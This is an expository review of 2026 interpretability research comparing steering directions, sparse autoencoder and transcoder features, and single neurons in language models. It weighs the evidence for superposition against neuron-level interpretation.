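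A direction can match a concept perfectly and still be nearly useless for control. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studied whether language models recognise invented people and things. One direction separated invented from real ones with an AUC of 1.000, but steering with it barely changed the model's behaviour and made fabrication worse. Another direction did make the model refuse to answer, though it was a weak detector. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models. In one test, rotating the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the other raised refusals from 13% to 60%.

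*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that the layer where a concept is easiest to read from a model's activity differs from the layer where it is easiest to steer. Steering generally worked best in layers before the concept's signal peaked, when later layers could still amplify the change. A feature and layer chosen for how well they match a concept could therefore both be poor choices for steering.

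### What predicts steering better?

Measures of how a direction relates to the output seem more promising. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well the directions for 24 groups of concepts line up with the model's output tokens, and found that better alignment predicted stronger steering. For continents, the alignment was 0.70 and steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.77. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the alignment was below 0.05 and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

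In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to amplify a feature to make a model refuse 10 percentage points more requests. Features whose directions were close to many others usually needed less amplification. The correlation was as strong as −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B but only about −0.2 to −0.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. If nearby features also promote refusal, amplifying one of them partly activates the others. The same mechanism could increase side effects, which the study did not measure.

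Before this test, Khan and colleagues picked the 300 features whose activity best distinguished harmful requests from ordinary text, then discarded those that barely affected the output. All 300 remained in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 75 did in one layer of Gemma-2-9B. A feature's activity is therefore a much more reliable guide to its effect on the output in some models than in others.

Even among features that experts would call relevant, a few can produce most of the effect on a model's output. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that most selected features had weak effects individually, while some worked better alone than all of them together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for producing it.

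A label can also be too narrow to describe a feature's effect on outputs. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that amplifying a feature labelled as mentions of tennis produced text about other sports. Even if the label accurately described the examples it was based on, it could have led a user to expect the wrong output.

### Better answers and error detection

Steering a model towards a topic such as tennis is a convenient test, but few people need a model that keeps returning to one topic. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. Improving a model's answers and finding its mistakes are two such uses.

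*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) selected features whose activity correlated with correct answers, then tested whether amplifying them helped. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the accuracy of Gemma-2 2B rose from 52.2% to 55.5%. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 47% to 74%, though with only 108 examples. On mathematical word problems, accuracy fell from 54% to 40% on average and varied widely between runs.

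One version of the method kept only features that improved results on separate validation questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, it started with the most correlated feature from each of 31 layers and kept 27 for refusing harmful requests, 24 for MMLU, and only 5 for a harder version of MMLU. So a feature that is active when the model does well often doesn't improve the model's results.

Cho and colleagues also steered with random features, and accuracy on MMLU dropped to 6%. They take this as evidence that selecting features by correlation is essential. But guessing among four answers would give 25%, so the random features must have disrupted the model so badly that it often gave no valid answer. A better control would use random features that affect the model's fluency about as much as the selected features do.

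Much of the gain on MMLU might come from getting the model to answer in the right format. In one run, forcing the original model to choose one of the four letters gave 55.4%, compared with 56.3% for steering. Cho and colleagues tested this explanation by removing all features related to punctuation and formatting. The remaining features, with labels about subjects such as medicine and chemistry, preserved 89% of the average gain. However, the labels, taken from Neuronpedia, describe what activates the features. A feature that is active on medical text could still affect the format of the answer, so a correct description of the input can mislead here too.

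A feature used to detect errors needs to be active at the right time but does not need to influence the output. The direction that *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* found for invented people and things might be a good warning of fabrication even though it cannot prevent fabrication. For error detection, a score that compares activity with a labelled concept therefore measures almost exactly what a user needs, provided that the test data resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.

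*From Correlation to Cause* supports this distinction. Changing the names or wording of the prompts substantially weakened the effects of the name-selective features, even where their activity stayed the same. The paper also estimates the savings from using these features to monitor a system that drafts replies to customers. If 2% of replies were wrong and each missed error cost $50, errors would cost $1,000 per 1,000 replies without a monitor and about $9 with one. The costs are assumed, and so is the error rate, since GPT-2 made no mistakes on the paper's initial test prompts.

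## Are single neurons the right thing to interpret in language models?

Most of the steering studies used features from sparse autoencoders, not single neurons. Researchers turned to these features in 2023 because neurons in language models seemed to mix unrelated meanings, with superposition as the leading explanation. In 2026 several groups re-examined neurons and found them easier to understand than researchers had thought. Their evidence is good for a neuron's strongest activations but much weaker for the rest of its activity.

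### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a model has to keep track of legal language, Hebrew text and DNA sequences, but has only two neurons for the job. It could store them like this:

| Passage contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 1 | 0 |
| Hebrew text | 0 | 1 |
| DNA sequence | 1 | 1 |

If n₁ and n₂ are the two activations, later units can recover the features with

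legal = max(0, n₁ − n₂)

Hebrew = max(0, n₂ − n₁)

DNA = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

Each formula gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other two. The scheme fails when features occur together. For example, a legal text in Hebrew sets both neurons to 1, so the later units detect DNA instead. But if each feature appears independently in 1% of passages, two or more occur together in only about 3 passages out of 10,000, or about 1% of those that contain any of the features. If each appeared in half of all passages, the scheme would fail half the time. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only for sparse features, which are absent from most inputs.

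Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it responds to both legal language and DNA. If the two are equally common, its IoU with each is about 0.5. The combination n₁ − n₂ matches legal language almost perfectly, which is the argument for interpreting directions instead of neurons. A real layer has thousands of neurons and room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so these directions interfere less than the three in this example.

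But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes. The features may be at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, the network may represent features nonlinearly, or it may compose its responses without having separate features. The earlier example of a car unit and a dog unit rotated by 45 degrees fits the first case. Both units are polysemantic, but they represent only two features, so nothing is compressed.

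Superposition may also be common in one part of a transformer and rare in another. For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which its attention heads and neurons read from and add to. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons of the feed-forward layers, also called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and because the stream has a greater need for compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 458,752 neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. If Linsefors is right, the success of sparse autoencoders on the residual stream is not evidence that neurons are hard to interpret.

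### Why researchers turned to learned features

In 2023 Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer. It produced more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for legal language, Hebrew text and DNA sequences. A human evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons rated the features much higher. According to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that argues for going back to neurons, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the evaluator could not form any hypothesis about it. Also in 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. After testing OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions, Huang and colleagues questioned whether neurons were the best level of analysis.

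In these studies, people and language models found it hard to describe neurons with the methods of 2023. This doesn't show that the network computes with the learned features. Heap and colleagues later found that features in randomly initialised models were about as easy to describe as those in trained models, so being easy to describe is weak evidence alone that a network computes with a feature.

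Neuron descriptions have also improved. In 2024 Transluce, a research organisation, described all 458,752 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and Transluce kept the one that best helped a second model predict the neuron's activations. These descriptions had an average quality score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a sample of neurons. The automatic descriptions had an advantage on this kind of score because each was the best of 20 candidates. Still, describing every neuron in a model had become routine, so the low ratings from 2023 are a poor guide to what is possible now.

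### How many neurons does a behaviour need?

An accurate description of a neuron may not help to explain any answer the model gives. Arora and colleagues therefore asked how many neurons it takes to reproduce one behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, subject-verb agreement, and whether it takes fewer sparse autoencoder features. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Each sentence is paired with one in which the subject changes number, here "The parent" instead of "The parents".

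To find the relevant neurons, they estimate how much each one contributes to the difference between the two sentences:

contribution = (activation on the sentence − activation on its partner) × slope

The slope is the change in m per unit of activation. If a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and a slope of 0.4, it would contribute 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. But the network is nonlinear, so the slope changes between the two activations. A common method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several steps between them (ten in this study). Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which freezes nonlinear parts of the network, such as the attention weights, at their values for the sentence being analyzed. RelP takes only one pass through the network.

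They then kept the neurons with the largest contributions, set all the others to their average activation, and calculated

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with the full model − m with no neurons)

Here "no neurons" means every neuron is set to its average value. If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with no neurons and 3.8 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness is the same ratio for the network without the circuit, and it should be close to zero.

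With about 200 neurons, both measures were almost perfect, and the circuits were as small as those made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the layer's output, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons' activations. Circuits made of these mixed values needed about 100 times as many parts. This fits the rotation test in vision, where randomly mixing units removed most of their matches with concepts.

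Two hundred is a small number, but the test is narrow. A neuron that promotes "are" and "is" equally has no effect on m, so it need not be in the circuit even if the model needs it to write English.

A small circuit can also be hard to read. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with large contributions. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions from Transluce and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the activations changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. But the groups leave out the other 234 neurons, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

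Their best evidence for single neurons comes from 50 questions about state capitals. By rescaling one neuron in layer 23, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of them.

### Groups of neurons

People chose these tasks, perhaps ones that happen to suit neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons without choosing tasks first. For each of ten million prompts, they found the five neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B that most influenced the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than expected by chance, then divided the resulting graph into groups.

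They tested the groups on new prompts by comparing the model's predictions before and after an intervention. The measure was the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of predictions are identical. A group had to pass three tests:

- Switching it off changes the predictions by at least 0.7.
- Switching off nearly all the neurons in the same layers, including the group, also changes them by at least 0.7.
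- Keeping the group while switching off nearly all the others in those layers changes them by at most 0.2.

One group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Switching it off on prompts that end in "an" gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Those layers contain 86,016 neurons. Keeping only these six and four others that are among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts gave a median of 0.053. Other groups complete parentheses, copy a filename from earlier in the text, or add numbers.

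Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for only 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers for 8.7%, and at least twelve of the model's 32 layers for 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining computations may need many neurons and that their search may have missed some groups.

The group of six neurons for "an" also complicates interpreting neurons one at a time. Like the two redundant airplane detectors, these neurons all push the prediction in the same direction, so removing any one of them does almost no damage. Neurons may be the right axes for describing a layer even if a single neuron is often too small a unit to explain what the model does.

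### Are learned features neurons in disguise?

Another possibility is that learned features and neurons are often the same thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Neurons in recent models also have a slightly different form from the simple one described at the beginning:

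a = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are two weighted sums of the input, and SiLU is a smooth version of the function that turns negative values into zero. The activation can be positive or negative, so researchers often treat a neuron's two signs, or poles, as separate units.

Each neuron and each transcoder feature has one direction that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if both of its directions closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of 13 public transcoders, neuron features accounted for roughly half of all feature activity. In the Gemma 3 models, their share in late layers rose from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest. Their share in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B was close to zero.

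A neuron feature is typically active about a third as often as its neuron, so the transcoder seems to have learned the neuron without many of its weaker activations. That could explain why features look cleaner than neurons. On a test of how easily one can tell a unit's activating texts from other texts, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the activating texts came from the top activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the full range.

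Shabalin and Piotrowski also write that *only* neuron features correspond stably to something in the network, but their counts are less clear-cut. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 78% of those were neuron features. In one with a million features, 22,000 had a match, but only 48% of those were neuron features, so more than 11,000 features recurred without corresponding to any single neuron. The larger problem for transcoders is that 98% of the million features did not recur, which makes it hard to regard those features as parts of the network.

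Learned features do better than neurons on very specific concepts. Sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues used on language models in 2023, tests whether a classifier can detect a concept from only a few units. Neurons matched or beat transcoders in all eight of Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparisons, but transcoders did better on some individual tasks that involved particular two-word phrases, so the researchers tested 1,500 more such phrases. The neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, but a high AUC is easy to get for a rare phrase. When the researchers looked at the text that activated each chosen unit most, the transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. For Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons, the neuron was active on the right phrase in 20.1% of cases.

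### Recursive generalization

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. The best-known example is an InceptionV1 circuit, found by Olah and Cammarata in 2019, in which a clean car detector appears to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought later neurons would recover the car signal from the mixture. Cammarata now reports that nothing does, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

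Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron develops new meanings from the ones it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

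The two explanations make different predictions about small networks. If superposition is right, a network with too few neurons should represent unrelated things with the same neuron. Under recursive generalization, its neurons should instead cover broader categories, such as all cars rather than one kind of car. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and saw broader categories in the small ones. This is a good test, but it used an image classifier, and the result depends on how people judge what a neuron's images have in common.

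That judgement is also the weak point of the 90% estimate. People can link almost any two things if they allow enough intermediate steps, so "one job with offshoots" could include many neurons that should count as failures. Counting each pole separately also raises the figure, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs counts as clean if each job has its own sign. Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on how these categories are defined and warns against relying on it too heavily.

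Watching neurons during training gives more convincing evidence of branching than judging them afterwards. If a neuron's meanings branch, each new meaning should be closely related to one the neuron already has. After training, researchers could show raters pairs of meanings from the same neuron, mixed with pairs from different neurons, without telling them which are which. If superposition is the main reason neurons have several meanings, raters should find both kinds of pair about equally unrelated.

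### What does 95% accuracy mean?

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write and test descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a language model could predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage "with 95% accuracy vs random text".

Whether 95% accuracy is impressive depends on how often the neuron fired in the test passages. If it fired in one passage out of 20, always answering "no" would also be right 95% of the time. The phrase "vs random text" suggests a mixture of activating and random passages. With equal numbers of each, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so 95% would be a strong result. Even then, as with the airplane unit, most of the positive predictions could be wrong on ordinary text, where the neuron may rarely fire.

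Testing on random text can also hide the fact that a description is too broad. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado. Since few random passages mention any American state, "American states" would probably score nearly as well as "Colorado". Including passages about other states, such as Utah and Kansas, would distinguish the two descriptions.

Two other tests avoid part of this problem. In one, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo, so the descriptions capture much of what matters for the output when a neuron is strongly active. In the other, agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions name something that activates the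 neurons, though other things may activate them too.

### Do the weaker activations matter?

All of this favours strong activations, so the case for interpreting single neurons depends on how much the weaker ones affect the model's predictions. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

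*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), points out that this calculation leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. The reply also measures how many neurons 23 other models and model sizes need to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises with size in the three other dense families tested, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

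These numbers don't refute the 90% estimate, because a model could need many neurons that each have a clear meaning. But they limit what anyone can expect to learn from reading neurons. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found account for a choice between two verb forms, while preserving a large model's full predictions takes hundreds of thousands of neurons.

The reply also questions how much of the cleanness comes from the neurons themselves. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when K-means sorted the same tokens, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

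### What a neuron adds to the output

In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 pushes later units towards both "legal" and "DNA" whenever it is active, and neuron 2 determines which concept is present. If real neurons worked like this, many of them would add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. This result is the most direct evidence against superposition among neurons, but it depends on the tool they used to translate a neuron's output into words.

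Part of the dispute over polysemantic neurons is about whether to interpret a neuron by the texts that activate it or by what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic by the first standard, but by the second it has one simple meaning, which Transluce's description of the activating texts doesn't mention. A concept score based on labelled texts would presumably rate this neuron poorly for both password cracking and the Gospels.

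In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons chosen with both sides in mind generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also report that these neurons steer models about as well as trained methods.

### Would the descriptions hold up on other texts?

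In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a BERT neuron that seemed to be about songs in one collection of texts and dates in another. A description of a neuron based on one collection may therefore not hold in another. The same could happen with learned features, since researchers usually describe those from the texts that activate them too.

Replying to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results come from and proposes harder ones, including gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. testingthewaters argues that people most want interpretability for behaviour they did not foresee. A description that works on encyclopedia articles may help little when someone is trying to make the model misbehave.

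### What would each side have to show?

Defenders of neurons would need to test a random sample of neurons from every layer, including the early ones, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found few features that match neurons. They should write the descriptions from one collection of texts and test them on another, using passages that almost fit the description as well as random ones, and report how often each neuron fires. They should also put random directions from the same layers through the same procedure. If the agents could describe those equally well, the result would reflect the agents' skill more than any special property of neurons. The labelling study that inneratom-ai has announced to test the 90% estimate could supply part of this evidence.

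Defenders of learned features would need to show that features without a matching neuron belong to the model and are not products of training the dictionary. Such features should recur in new training runs, and removing one should change the outputs that its description predicts. Two-word phrases are a good place to start because neurons seldom represent them cleanly. Researchers could remove the feature for a phrase and, separately, the neurons that match the phrase best. There would be a strong reason to prefer the feature if removing it disrupted only what the model predicts after that phrase, while removing the neurons also damaged unrelated predictions.
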